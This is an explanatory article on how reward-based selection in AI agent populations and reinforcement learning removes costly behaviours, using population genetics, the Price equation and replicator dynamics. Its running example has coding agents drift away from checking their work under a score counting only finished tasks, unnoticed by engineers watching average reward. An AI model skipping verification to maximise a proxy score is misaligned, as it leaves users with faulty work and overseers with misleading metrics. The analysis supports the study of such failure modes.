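# Selection pressure in reward-optimised populations of agents: how costly behaviours disappear without intent

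## Populations, reward and selection

Selection pressure is the systematic tendency of a behaviour to become more or less common in a population because it affects how many copies its bearers leave. Biologists developed the idea for organisms, which survive and reproduce at different rates. It applies equally to artificial systems in which some process scores agents and then copies, keeps or strengthens the higher-scoring ones. A behaviour that lowers an agent's score tends to become rarer in such a system, whether or not anyone intends to remove it.

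Suppose a thousand coding agents, language models that write and run software with little supervision, each work through a queue of tasks for a day. Some check their work before handing it in, by trying the code on unusual inputs and repairing what fails. A checking agent hands in 95 tasks in the time an otherwise identical agent hands in 100. The score is the number of tasks handed in, and faults that a check would have caught do not lower it. Overnight, the training process fills the next day's thousand places with copies of the agents in proportion to their scores. If half the agents check on the first day, about 48.7 per cent do on the second, and the share keeps falling until checking agents are rare. This happens without anyone deciding against checking, even if the people who wrote the score favoured it and no agent noticed that it reduced output.

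An *agent* is any system that acts and receives a score for its actions, such as a coding agent, a robot controller or a simulated organism. Its *policy* is the rule or network that determines how probable each action is in each situation. The checking agents' policy makes them very likely to run a test once the code is complete. The *reward* is the number by which a training or selection process scores behaviour. It may differ from what the designers want; in the example, they want working software, but the reward counts finished tasks. A *round* is one cycle of acting, scoring and copying or updating. It corresponds to a generation in biology and lasts a day in the example.

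A *population* is a set of agents, or of behaviours sampled from one policy, whose *shares* (the fractions of the population that show a given behaviour) change according to reward. A *lineage* is an agent together with the copies and modified copies descended from it. Harris (2026) defines shares and lineages formally in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. There, a trait is a yes-or-no property of programs, its population share is the summed frequency of the programs that have it, and a program's lineage contains all its descendants, however little they resemble it. A trait "dies out" in this theory if its share tends to zero over time, though some programs may still have it at any given time.

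*Fitness* is the expected number of copies an agent leaves in the next round. The definition uses the expected number because the actual number also depends on luck. A server fault may wipe out an excellent agent before it is copied, but that doesn't make the agent less fit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, most philosophers of biology treat fitness as a disposition, like fragility, which a glass has even if it never breaks. Changes in shares that come from luck alone are called *drift*, which has a larger effect in small populations.

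The expected number of offspring in one round does not determine how a lineage grows over many rounds. The philosopher Robert Brandon compared an organism that leaves two offspring every year with one that leaves one and three in alternate years. Both average two a year, but over every two years the first lineage grows fourfold and the second threefold. In *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish the short-term fitness that a modeller assigns to a type from the long-term fate of its lineage, which the modeller has to derive.

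They also distinguish absolute fitness, the expected number of surviving offspring, from relative fitness, measured against the other types present. Only relative fitness affects shares. A type's expected share in the next round is its present share times its fitness, divided by the population's mean fitness, which gives the 48.7 per cent (0.5 × 0.95 ÷ 0.975). Smith and colleagues point out a drawback of this simplification. If something outside the model fixes the size of the population, the population never shrinks, however badly its members do. In the example, a computing budget fixes the number of places at a thousand, and the shares would change in exactly the same way if every agent's output fell by half.

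### Darwin's three conditions

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, reduce Darwin's argument to three requirements:

1. The members of the population vary.
2. The variation has consequences for survival or reproduction.
3. The variation is heritable.

The coding agents meet all three conditions. Some check and some do not, the checkers leave fewer copies, and a copy of a checking agent also checks. The process stops if any one of these conditions is missing. If all thousand agents check, there is no difference to select on. If the score makes up for the output lost to checking, checkers leave as many copies as the rest. And if each agent tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to check that day, the agents that did not check still leave more copies overnight, but half of those copies check the next day because they toss coins too.

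The conditions for selection do not include a goal. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) gave the version that biologists and philosophers cite most, and stressed that it specifies neither a mechanism of inheritance nor a reason for the difference in reproduction. Selection does not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in a surplus of broth undergo selection if one divides faster.

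Selection requires neither organisms nor purposes, as an experiment by Spiegelman and colleagues shows. They put RNA molecules in a solution with an enzyme that copies them, and occasional copying errors produced variants. When the solution contained a substance that hinders copying, one variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1, so the variant became more common. Without the substance, both doubled every minute and the variant had no advantage. Similarly, checking puts an agent at a disadvantage only under particular scoring rules.

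Later writers have loosened the conditions further. Lewontin originally required fitness itself to be heritable. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) shows that this is unnecessary, using a population in which tall individuals have more offspring for one generation only. If height is heritable, the next generation is taller, even though the advantage has gone. Inheritance can also be imperfect, since offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble individuals picked at random. (Harris uses a stricter sense, in which a heritable trait passes to every descendant.) The variation doesn't have to be random either, which matters for artificial agents because engineers, and increasingly the systems themselves, propose changes for a purpose.

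A training process can meet the conditions for selection even though people design it. Godfrey-Smith gives the distinction between natural and artificial selection no theoretical weight within biology. A pigeon breeder has a goal, as does a person who designs a score, but whether the conditions hold does not depend on that goal, and some of the traits that change are ones the breeder never thought about.

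The word "selection" has drawn objections from the start because it seems to imply an agent. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Natural Selection* traces the objection to the botanist Asa Gray, who complained in 1857, before the *Origin of Species* appeared, that Darwin was treating natural selection as an agent. In the third edition, Darwin answered critics who thought the term implied conscious choice. He wrote that chemists speak of elective affinities although no acid elects its base, and that writers speak of gravity as ruling the planets. He conceded that the term was literally "a misnomer", which he changed to "false term" from 1869, according to the comparison of editions at Darwin Online.

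### What makes a behaviour costly

A *costly behaviour* lowers an agent's reward compared with an otherwise identical agent without it. Its *cost*, *c*, is the fraction of fitness the agent loses in one round by showing the behaviour. The check uses *c* = 0.05.

That figure depends on the copying rule as well as on the lost output. Suppose the training process instead kept the better half of the agents and copied each survivor once. If the agents differed only in whether they checked, and half of them did, the checkers would make up the whole lower half and disappear in one round. If outputs ranged from 20 tasks to 200 for other reasons, a 5 per cent loss would move few checkers into the lower half, and their share of the population would fall only slightly.

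Money and effort count only if they enter the reward. If an agent runs up a large bill for a paid testing service and the score doesn't include the bill, the expense has no effect on the agent's share of the population. Conversely, checking could save the company that runs the agents far more in later repairs than it loses in output and still be costly in the sense used here, because the agent's score includes the lost output but not the savings.

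Harm to the population is also a separate matter, as academic research illustrates. The statistical power of a study is its chance of detecting a real effect. Low-power studies are cheap, so a laboratory can run many of them and publish more, but this fills the literature with false findings. Smaldino and McElreath argue that science as a whole gains more from high power than the individual scientist does. If publications are the reward, high power is the costly behaviour and low power is the harmful one. Across the 44 reviews Smaldino and McElreath collected, covering 1960 to 2011, average power to detect small effects was 0.24, with no sign of improvement. They name two possible explanations, selection among laboratories and researchers knowingly cutting corners for their careers, and the power figures are consistent with both. In their computer model, every researcher is honest and methods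 still deteriorate, which shows that selection is sufficient to worsen methods without intent.

Biologists who study cooperation measure cost differently. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) defines a behaviour as costly if it reduces the actor's own number of surviving offspring over its whole life, whatever happens to its neighbours. That definition suits the question of why organisms help one another at all. A training process compares agents with their current competitors at the end of each round and then copies or updates them, so population shares change with relative cost per round. The two measures can disagree, as variations on the check show.

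If the score begins to penalise faults, so that checked work earns 8 per cent more per task, a checking agent collects 0.95 × 1.08, or about 1.03, times the reward of its unchecking twin. The check still takes time, but it now increases the agent's overall reward, so checking agents become a larger share of the population. This requires a bonus of more than roughly 5.3 per cent. A smaller bonus reduces the disadvantage of checking but does not remove it.

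If the platform runs the check on all submissions and deducts 5 per cent of every agent's output, an agent disposed to check loses exactly as much as one that is not. The relative cost is zero and the shares do not change, although the population produces 5 per cent less. On the biologists' measure, a behaviour that reduced an actor's offspring would be costly even if it reduced everyone else's by the same proportion. A population in which all thousand agents check because of their own policies looks similar from outside but is much less stable. The shares do not change while every agent checks, but each agent still bears the cost, so the first modified copy that omits the check will outproduce the rest.

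A check may bring no benefit until ten rounds later, perhaps because it keeps faults out of code that the agent's descendants will have to build on. Until then, checking puts an agent at a disadvantage in every round. If that disadvantage is 5 per cent per round, the ratio of checkers to non-checkers falls to about 60 per cent of its starting value after ten rounds. The lifetime measure of West and colleagues would weigh the later benefit against the earlier losses, provided that the same individual lived to receive it. A process that copies agents after every round does not count the benefit before it arrives, and by then it can help only the checkers that remain.

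### Where such populations occur

Populations whose shares follow a reward turn up in several parts of machine learning, and they differ in what does the copying.

- In an evolutionary algorithm, a programmer writes down a fitness function, and the algorithm scores candidate solutions with it and breeds the next generation from the better ones.
- In population-based training, several networks learn side by side. At intervals the weaker ones give way to copies of the stronger, with altered training settings.
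- A single network can produce many different attempts at one task. Here the population consists of behaviours, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more probable next time, so that probabilities do the work of shares.
- Developers keep some versions of a model and drop others, on the strength of test results, sales or their own judgement.

The last of these fits the three conditions least well. Godfrey-Smith discusses a population in which one type dies of disease faster than another while nobody reproduces. The types' shares of the population change, but he largely agrees with those who regard pure culling as only part of natural selection. Dropping a model version is culling in this sense. It becomes full selection once developers build the next version from the one they kept, by training it further or reusing its design. Harris models a process of this kind, in which programs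 design their successors and a program's fitness is the amount of computing power that humans allot to its descendants. Human control of the hardware is an assumption of the model, which does not describe how any actual company chooses.

Simulations of bare survival use no reward. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes one from Harvard's Kempner Institute, in which thousands of agents with small neural networks gather food and water on a grid, reproduce with random mutations and die. The agents have no stated objective and no learning signal. In a reward-based population, by contrast, someone has defined the reward that determines which agents are copied, and can change it.

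## A model in which a costly behaviour disappears

The share of agents that show a costly behaviour and the reward each loses by showing it are enough to predict how fast the behaviour disappears from a large population, as long as the reward and copying rules stay the same.

### Two types of agent

Call the share *x*. Agents without the behaviour have a fitness of 1, and agents with it have a fitness of 1 − *c*. Out of every 1,000 agents, the 1,000*x* that show the behaviour contribute 1,000*x*(1 − *c*) copies to the next round, and the rest contribute 1,000(1 − *x*). Together that makes 1,000(1 − *cx*) copies. Dividing the copies that show the behaviour by all the copies gives the new share:

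*x*′ = *x*(1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *cx*)

The total falls slightly short of 1,000. If the process fills the remaining places in the same proportions, the share stays as calculated.

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the number of agents with the behaviour divided by the number without it. Each round multiplies the odds by 1 − *c*, whatever the share. If half the coding agents check their work, the odds are 1. If *c* is 0.05, the odds fall to 0.95, 0.9025 and 0.857 over the next three rounds, or shares of 48.7, 47.4 and 46.2 per cent. Felsenstein (2019), in *Theoretical Evolutionary Genetics*, credits the basic equations to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who published them in 1924.

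LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* solves the same equation for the number of rounds *t* between any two shares:

*t* = ln(starting odds ÷ final odds) ÷ −ln(1 − *c*)

For the behaviour to fall from 99 per cent of agents to 1 per cent, the odds have to shrink from 99 to 1/99, a factor of 9,801. That takes about 180 rounds at a cost of 0.05 and about 915 at a cost of 0.01. The number of rounds is roughly inversely proportional to the cost, so a small cost delays the behaviour's disappearance but does not prevent it.

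The share of agents that check falls slowly at first and again near the end. At a cost of 0.05, it takes 47 rounds to fall from 99 to 90 per cent, 86 to fall from 90 to 10, and another 47 to reach 1 per cent. After the first 20 rounds, 97.3 per cent of agents still check. The change in one round is −*cx*(1 − *x*) ÷ (1 − *cx*), and *x*(1 − *x*) is largest when the two types are equally common. When nearly every agent checks, the few that don't make too few extra copies to change the share much. Someone who inspected only the early rounds could easily conclude that the behaviour was stable.

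The time checking takes to disappear grows slowly with population size. At a cost of 0.05, a population of a thousand takes about 270 rounds to go from 999 checking agents to one, and a population of a million takes about 540 rounds to go from 999,999 to one.

The formula can also estimate a cost from an observed change in shares. LibreTexts gives data for a macaque that was infected with a hybrid of the human and simian immunodeficiency viruses and given an antiviral drug twelve weeks later. A resistant variant made up about 65 per cent of the virus by week 16 and all of it by week 20. An exercise on the page assumes that the variant began as one copy among 150,000 shortly after treatment started, and that a viral generation lasts a day. Under these assumptions, the formula puts the cost of being sensitive to the drug at about 36 per cent per generation. If the variant arose a week later,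 the estimate rises to about 45 per cent, so the method's accuracy depends on the guess about the starting share.

### The Price equation

The two-type model applies to behaviours that an agent either shows or lacks. An equation by the population geneticist George Price applies to any measurable trait, such as the number of tests an agent runs, and allows copies to differ from the original. Harris derives it for genetic types in a population of organisms, and the derivation below follows the same steps for individual agents.

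Write *z* for an agent's value of the trait and *Z* for the population average. Write *f* for the agent's fitness and *F* for average fitness, so that *f*/*F* is the agent's relative fitness, which averages 1. Finally, let *z*′ be the average value of the trait among the agent's copies. The next round contains each agent's copies in proportion to *f*/*F*, so its average is

*Z*′ = average of (*f*/*F*) × *z*′

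Now split *z*′ into the agent's own value *z* and the difference *z*′ − *z* that arises in copying, and subtract the old average *Z* from both sides:

*Z*′ − *Z* = [average of (*f*/*F*) × *z*, minus *Z*] + average of (*f*/*F*)(*z*′ − *z*)

Because relative fitness averages 1, the expression in square brackets is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. That is the definition of a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities go up and down together. The result is the Price equation:

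*Z*′ − *Z* = Cov(*f*/*F*, *z*) + average of (*f*/*F*)(*z*′ − *z*)

The covariance is the selection term. It is negative when agents with more of the trait leave fewer copies. The transmission term measures how much copies differ from their originals, weighted by how many copies each agent leaves.

To test the equation against the two-type model, let *z* be 1 for an agent that checks and 0 for one that doesn't, so that *Z* is the share of agents that check. At *x* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.05, average fitness is 0.975. The average of *f* × *z* is 0.475, and the product of the averages is 0.4875, so the covariance of *f* and *z* is −0.0125. Divided by average fitness, this is −0.0128. Copies of checking agents also check, so the transmission term is zero and the share falls by 0.0128, from 0.5 to about 0.487.

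For the agents that toss a coin each morning, the two terms cancel. If half of them check today, the selection term is again −0.0128. Half of every agent's copies will check tomorrow, so the transmission term is +0.0128 and the share stays at one half.

Selection and transmission often have opposite effects on a trait. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) describes a balance in which selection improves a trait while errors in transmission degrade it. The transmission term is weighted by fitness, so an agent that leaves few copies contributes little to that term even if its copies are very unlike it.

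How much of a change counts as selection depends partly on how one writes the equation. The next paper in the series, *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), discusses a version that uses the covariance between fitness and the trait in the *offspring*, and leaves fitness out of the transmission term. For the coin-tossing agents, this version gives zero for both terms instead of two quantities that cancel. The philosopher Samir Okasha strongly favours it because it puts all the effects of fitness in one term. Both versions give the same total, and the paper describes advantages and drawbacks of each.

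The Price equation holds whatever causes the fitness differences, but this generality limits what it can predict. *Universal constraints on selection strength in lineage trees* (2020) describes it as a way to separate the effects of selection from other effects, not as a formula for computing them. Predicting the share 50 rounds ahead requires knowing the fitnesses and the pattern of copying in each of those rounds, which the two-type model assumes.

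### Average reward rises as the behaviour declines

The trait in the Price equation can be fitness itself. If copies are faithful and each type's fitness stays constant, the transmission term vanishes, and the covariance of fitness with itself is its variance:

*F*′ − *F* = Var(*f*) ÷ *F*

This is a version of Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Variance cannot be negative, so average fitness rises until no differences in fitness remain.

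In the two-type model the variance is *c*²*x*(1 − *x*). At *x* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.05 that is 0.000625, and dividing by 0.975 gives a rise of 0.00064 in the average score. The share of checking agents falls by 0.0128 in the same round. As that share falls from 99 to 1 per cent, average output in the coding example rises from 95.05 tasks a day to 99.95. An engineer who follows only the average score will see a small, steady improvement but no sign that the agents are ceasing to check their work.

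The improvement is even harder to notice when the behaviour is less costly, because the share falls at a rate proportional to *c* and the average reward rises at a rate proportional to *c*². Cutting the cost from 0.05 to 0.01 makes the share fall about five times more slowly and the average reward rise about 25 times more slowly.

The theorem covers only the part of the change caused by selection. A worked problem in the Evolution textbook's *Chapter 17 Answers* follows a dozen individuals with two versions of a gene. The theorem predicts that average fitness will rise by 0.356, but it rises by only 0.133. The theorem assumes that each version's average fitness stays constant, but from the first generation to the second, one version's fell from 2 to 1.5 and the other's rose from 0.667 to 1. Artificial agents can also violate this assumption. If an agent's score is the proportion of matches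 it wins against others in its population, the average score is always one half, however much the agents improve.

The theorem also fails when copying is unfaithful. In biology most mutations reduce fitness, so Harris expects selection to raise average fitness and mutation to lower it. For programs that design their successors, he gives an extreme case in which each program designs exactly one successor, different from itself. Only one type exists at a time, so there is no variance in fitness and the selection term is zero. All change comes from transmission, and fitness can fall towards zero if each design is worse than the last.

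### New variation leaves a remnant

So far, a behaviour that has gone cannot return. Suppose instead that modifications introduce it into a fraction *m* of the copies of agents that lack it. The share of agents *without* the behaviour is 1 − *x*. Selection divides this share by the average fitness, 1 − *cx*, and new variation then multiplies it by 1 − *m*. The share stays constant when the two effects cancel, which requires 1 − *m* = 1 − *cx*, or

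*x* = *m* ÷ *c*

If one copy in a thousand gains the behaviour (*m* = 0.001) and the cost *c* is 0.05, about 2 per cent of agents continue to show it. At a cost of 0.01, 10 per cent do. If *m* is larger than *c*, copies gain the behaviour faster than selection removes it, and it spreads to the whole population.

Felsenstein explains the formula intuitively. A rare costly variant has a probability *c* of being eliminated in each round, so it lasts 1/*c* rounds on average, or 20 rounds when *c* is 0.05. The population therefore holds about 20 rounds' worth of new variants at any time. The same reasoning also implies that if new variants stop appearing, the remaining ones fade over a few multiples of 20 rounds.

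The average reward does not show how costly a surviving behaviour is. At the balance point it equals 1 − *m*, whatever the value of *c*, because a more costly behaviour is proportionally rarer. Felsenstein calls this the Haldane–Muller principle, after the two biologists who worked it out.

His example concerns mutations that break a working gene, which happen easily. Checking code is also a working skill, and a random modification is more likely to destroy it than to create it, so *m* may be very small. If modifications also remove the behaviour from a fraction *v* of the copies of agents that have it, the remnant shrinks to about *m* ÷ (*c* + *v*). With *m* = 0.001 and both *c* and *v* at 0.05, the remnant is about 1 per cent, compared with 2 per cent when *v* is zero. Engineers could raise *m* far above the rate produced by random variation by deliberately reintroducing checking.

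Frequent modification also changes which policies succeed. Harris describes an effect that biologists call "survival of the flattest". If a policy earns a very high reward only when ten settings are almost exactly right, most of its modified copies do badly. Over many rounds, its lineage can lose to one with a lower reward that tolerates changes. In his model, both the random changes and the peak in fitness follow bell curves. If the variance of the changes in each setting is a tenth of the squared width of the peak, the lineage's long-run growth is only about a fifth of what its best member could achieve. Harris cites experiments with viruses that match the prediction. A behaviour that lowered an agent's reward by 5 per cent but protected its copies from harmful modifications could spread for this reason.

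### Drift in small populations

The equations above give expected shares, and actual shares also vary by chance. In a population of ten, a costly behaviour can spread to every agent through luck. Population geneticists call this outcome fixation. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived its probability by treating the changes in shares as a continuous random process. He wrote out the simplest case for organisms with two copies of each gene. The version for organisms with one copy, which Barton (2016) gives in his lecture notes, suits agents that the process copies whole:

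*U* = (1 − exp(−2*Nsp*)) ÷ (1 − exp(−2*Ns*))

Here *N* is the number of agents, *p* is the behaviour's starting share and *s* is its fitness advantage. For a costly behaviour, *s* is negative and equals −*c*. As *s* approaches zero, *U* approaches *p*, so a behaviour with no effect on fitness has a chance of fixation equal to its starting share.

Suppose checking has a cost of 0.05 and half the agents check at the start. In a population of ten, the probability that every agent eventually checks is about 38 per cent, not far below the 50 per cent for a cost-free behaviour. In a population of 100, it is 0.7 per cent. If only one agent checks at the start, the probability is 6.1 per cent among ten agents, compared with 10 per cent for a cost-free behaviour. Among 100 agents, it is about one in 210,000, compared with one in 100.

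Kimura assumed a large population and small changes per round, so his formula may be inaccurate for ten agents. Felsenstein tested it against exact calculations for a population with 20 gene copies. With a 10 per cent advantage and a starting share of one half, the formula gives a fixation probability of 0.881, and the exact value is 0.871.

How agents are copied affects the numbers more. Kimura's formula, in the form given here, suits a process that replaces the whole population each round. In the Moran process, a copy of one agent replaces another agent at each step. *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process* gives the corresponding formula. For a single agent with a relative fitness of 0.95, it yields a probability of 7.9 per cent in a population of ten and about three in 10,000 in a population of 100. The second figure is more than 60 times the one from Kimura's formula.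 In both formulas, the probability falls exponentially as the population grows.

Felsenstein suggests, as a rule of thumb, that selection starts to matter when it removes at least one individual every two generations. For agents copied whole, that means *Nc* of about one half. The threshold is therefore about 10 agents when the cost is 0.05 and about 50 when it is 0.01.

Chance also helps preserve a behaviour that every agent shows. The first modified copy that omits the check has an advantage of about 5.3 per cent (1 ÷ 0.95), but because it is only one agent, one unlucky round can end its lineage. In a large population, the probability that its lineage takes over is roughly twice its advantage, or about one in ten. Felsenstein notes that nearly all the losses happen within the first few generations, and that a lineage that survives them grows quite smoothly.

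Over a very long time, a small population switches back and forth between all agents checking and none checking. According to Barton, the ratio of the fixation probabilities in the two directions is exp(2*Ns*). If new variants are rare and arise equally often in both directions, a population of ten agents with a cost of 0.05 will spend about 27 per cent of the time with every agent checking. With 100 agents, this falls to about one round in 22,000.

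### Copying only the best

The two-type model copies agents in proportion to their reward. Many selection processes instead rank agents and copy only those above a cutoff. Plant and animal breeders do the same, and their textbooks call it truncation selection.

Suppose rewards follow a bell curve with an average of about 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the process copies only the top 20 per cent of agents. Checking lowers an agent's reward by 0.01. Under proportional copying, that would be a disadvantage of 1 per cent. Under truncation, the disadvantage depends on how many agents the loss moves below the cutoff.

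The agents above the cutoff average 1.40 standard deviations more than the population. Breeders call this number the selection intensity. It also determines how crowded the curve is at the cutoff. The density of agents there equals the intensity times the fraction copied, divided by the standard deviation: 1.40 × 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 5.6 per unit of reward. A loss of 0.01 therefore pushes about 5.6 per cent of checking agents below the line. Without the loss, 20 per cent of them would have been above it, so they leave about 28 per cent fewer copies than they otherwise would. In general, the disadvantage is roughly

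selection intensity × cost ÷ standard deviation

Felsenstein derives this approximation for effects that are small relative to the spread. When checking agents are rare, a calculation from the full bell curve shows how much the approximation overstates the disadvantage under stricter selection.

| Fraction copied | Selection intensity | Disadvantage, approximate formula | Disadvantage, full bell curve |
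|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 16% | 16% |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 28% | 26% |
| Top 10% | 1.76 | 35% | 31% |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 53% | 42% |

If the top 20 per cent of agents were copied, the share of agents that check would fall from 99 to 1 per cent in about 30 rounds. With the same loss of reward from checking, this fall would take about 915 rounds if agents were copied in proportion to their reward.

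The spread of rewards matters as much as the cutoff. With a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.05, the same check would be a disadvantage of only about 2.8 per cent. This calculation is the same whether the spread comes from skill or luck. But differences in skill are heritable, and repeated selection tends to reduce them. As the agents become more alike, a loss of reward that was once minor has more effect on which ones are selected.

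Strict selection also increases drift. Keeping the top 1 per cent of a thousand agents leaves ten parents for the next round, and their traits partly reflect luck. Felsenstein reports a result by the geneticist Alan Robertson that, for a fixed number of candidates, stricter selection gives a faster immediate response, but keeping the upper half gives the greatest long-run improvement.

### Assumptions

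The calculations assume that the behaviour is heritable. If it is only partly heritable, the response to selection is smaller. In an example from Felsenstein, mice average 20 grams and a breeder mates the heaviest tenth, which average 23.5 grams. With a heritability of 0.3, 30 per cent of the parents' 3.5-gram advantage appears in the offspring, which average about 21.1 grams. Selection against a costly behaviour likewise has less effect if copies often do not resemble the original.

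The cost is also constant in the model, although small changes in the reward can alter it. If every agent loses 20 tasks a day to a slow server, checking agents hand in 75 tasks while the others hand in 80, so the cost rises from 5 to 6.25 per cent. The cost can also vary at random. Kimura showed that when an advantage fluctuates enough between generations, the favoured type can disappear even from a very large population.

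The behaviour also brings no benefit to the agents that show it, either in later rounds or through the agents around them. A benefit that reaches all agents equally does not preserve the behaviour, because it leaves relative fitness unchanged.

The last assumption is that the behaviour is not linked to other traits. Suppose the checking agents all happen to descend from one agent with a better planning method, which raises output by 10 per cent. Their fitness relative to the others is then 0.95 × 1.10, or 1.045. The covariance in the Price equation is positive, so checking spreads even though it still lowers each of these agents' fitness by 5 per cent. The process copies whole agents, so the check and the planning method stay together until a modified copy keeps the method and drops the check.

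## How reinforcement learning removes a costly behaviour from one network

The two-type model describes a process that copies whole agents. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a single network instead, selecting among the different things it might do on the same task. The probability *p* that the network checks its code replaces the share of agents that check.

### One policy as a population of behaviours

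A network that checks its code with probability 0.5 will do so in about 500 of every 1,000 attempts. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this correspondence between an action's probability and its share of attempts the "population-policy equivalence" and credits it to Bloembergen and colleagues (2015).

The update that comes closest to copying is an exponentiated one:

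new probability = old probability × exp(*η* × reward) ÷ total

*η* is the step size, and the total is the sum of the same product over all behaviours, so the new probabilities add up to 1. The update is the copying rule of the population model, with exp(*η* × reward) as the fitness. If an unchecked attempt gets a reward of 1 and a checked one gets 0.95, each update with a step size of 1 multiplies the odds of checking by exp(−0.05), or about 0.951, compared with 0.95 in the population of agents.

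The cost *c* is now a difference in reward rather than a fraction of it. Adding 10 to every reward has no effect on an exponentiated update, but under proportional copying it would shrink a 5 per cent disadvantage to less than half a per cent.

When the steps are small, exp(*η* × reward) is close to 1 + *η* × reward, and the change in a behaviour's probability becomes

*η* × probability × (its reward − average reward)

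This is the replicator equation, the standard model of how shares change in evolutionary game theory. Online learning researchers call the exponentiated update Hedge. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) explain that Hedge is equivalent to the replicator equation in discrete rounds.

A learner can follow the replicator equation on average without calculating exponentials. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, studied a learning rule that the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller had proposed in the 1950s. In a simple version, the learner tries one behaviour, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and raises that behaviour's probability by *η* × reward × the combined probability of the other behaviours. Starting from *p* = 0.5, a checked attempt raises the probability of checking by 0.475*η*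 and an unchecked one lowers it by 0.5*η*. The average change is −0.0125*η*, as in the replicator equation. Every attempt, checked or not, makes the behaviour just tried more probable, and checking declines only because unchecked attempts earn slightly more reward.

Börgers and Sarin proved that the learning process converges to the replicator dynamics as the steps become small and frequent. However, in the abstract of their working paper, they limit this result to certain conditions and say that outside them a second effect, "probability matching", also shapes the learning.

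### Ordinary policy gradients are slower

A language model produces a number called a logit for each option, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Policy-gradient training moves the network's parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. In the simplest case, each behaviour has a logit of its own, and a step of size 1 changes that logit by

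probability × (its reward − average reward)

In the replicator equation, the logit changes by the bracket alone. The extra factor of the behaviour's own probability alters the speed considerably.

With two behaviours, the average reward is 1 − *cp*. At each step, the logit for checking changes by *p* × [(1 − *c*) − (1 − *cp*)], which is −*cp*(1 − *p*), and the logit for not checking rises by the same amount. The log-odds of checking are the difference between the two logits, so they fall by 2*cp*(1 − *p*) per step. Under the exponentiated update, they fall by *c* per step.

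At *p* = 0.5, the policy gradient is half as fast as the exponentiated update, and at *p* = 0.01 it is about a fiftieth as fast. The network learns about a behaviour from the attempts that contain it, and few attempts contain a rare behaviour. Replicator-style training from samples has to compensate by weighting each sampled action by one divided by its probability. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) show in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that this weight cancels out of the softmax policy gradient but not out of the replicator version, which makes the replicator updates noisier.

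Once checking is rare, its probability *p* falls by about 2*cp*² per step, so *p* ≈ 1/(2*ct*) after *t* steps. This is much slower than exponential decline. The table gives the number of steps needed at a cost of 0.05 and a step size of 1.

| Fall in the probability of checking | Exponentiated update | Softmax policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 10% | 44 | 133 |
| From 50% to 1% | 92 | about 1,080 |
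| From 50% to 0.1% | 138 | about 10,100 |

The initial fall from 99 to 50 per cent is just as slow, taking about 1,080 steps, because attempts *without* a check are rare at first.

*Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) treats the replicator equation as an idealised simplification of ordinary training. Higher-scoring behaviours gain probability relative to lower-scoring ones under both rules, but the two-behaviour calculation doesn't support the paper's claim that the gain is exponential in both cases. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that natural-gradient methods, which measure the size of an update by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the parameters, do recover the replicator equation.

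The extra factor also affects how fast a behaviour recovers when the reward changes. Hennes and colleagues tested this in matching pennies, where the learner wins by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent played heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest, and the learner had a third option that always lost. The exponentiated update's shortfall against the best fixed choice stayed constant however long the game was, while the policy gradient's grew in proportion to the game's length, even with the step size tuned for each length. Checking could likewise take a long time to recover if the score began to reward it only after it had become rare.

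Under a policy gradient, a behaviour can become less common relative to an alternative that receives the same reward. Suppose 10 per cent of attempts are correct and checked, 40 per cent are correct and unchecked, and 50 per cent are wrong. Correct attempts receive a reward of 1, whether or not they are checked, and wrong ones receive 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the logit for checked attempts rises by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the logit for unchecked correct ones by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of checked to unchecked correct attempts would stay at one to four. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), an analysis of training with unreliable automatic checkers, derives the same rich-get-richer effect among correct answers, provided that the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. A decline in checking therefore doesn't prove that checking lowers the reward.

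### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

Training often includes a penalty that keeps the network close to the policy it started from. The quantity to maximise is then

average reward − *β* × KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over attempts by the trained policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of an attempt's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and *β* sets how strongly training penalises divergence from the starting policy.

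*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one behaviour to another must bring no gain, so the reward minus *β* × log(trained probability ÷ starting probability) must be the same for every behaviour. Rearranged, this gives

trained probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward ÷ *β*)

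The penalised optimum multiplies the starting odds of checking by exp(−*c*/*β*). With *c* = 0.05:

| *β* | Odds multiplied by | Checking, from 50% | Checking, from 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 38% | 98% |
| 0.04 | 0.29 | 22% | 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.7% | 40% |

The formula has the same form as the exponentiated update, so the penalty has the same effect as stopping selection after a fixed number of rounds. With *β* = 0.1, the policy ends up where ten updates with a step size of 1 would leave it, and *β* = 0.01 corresponds to a hundred updates.

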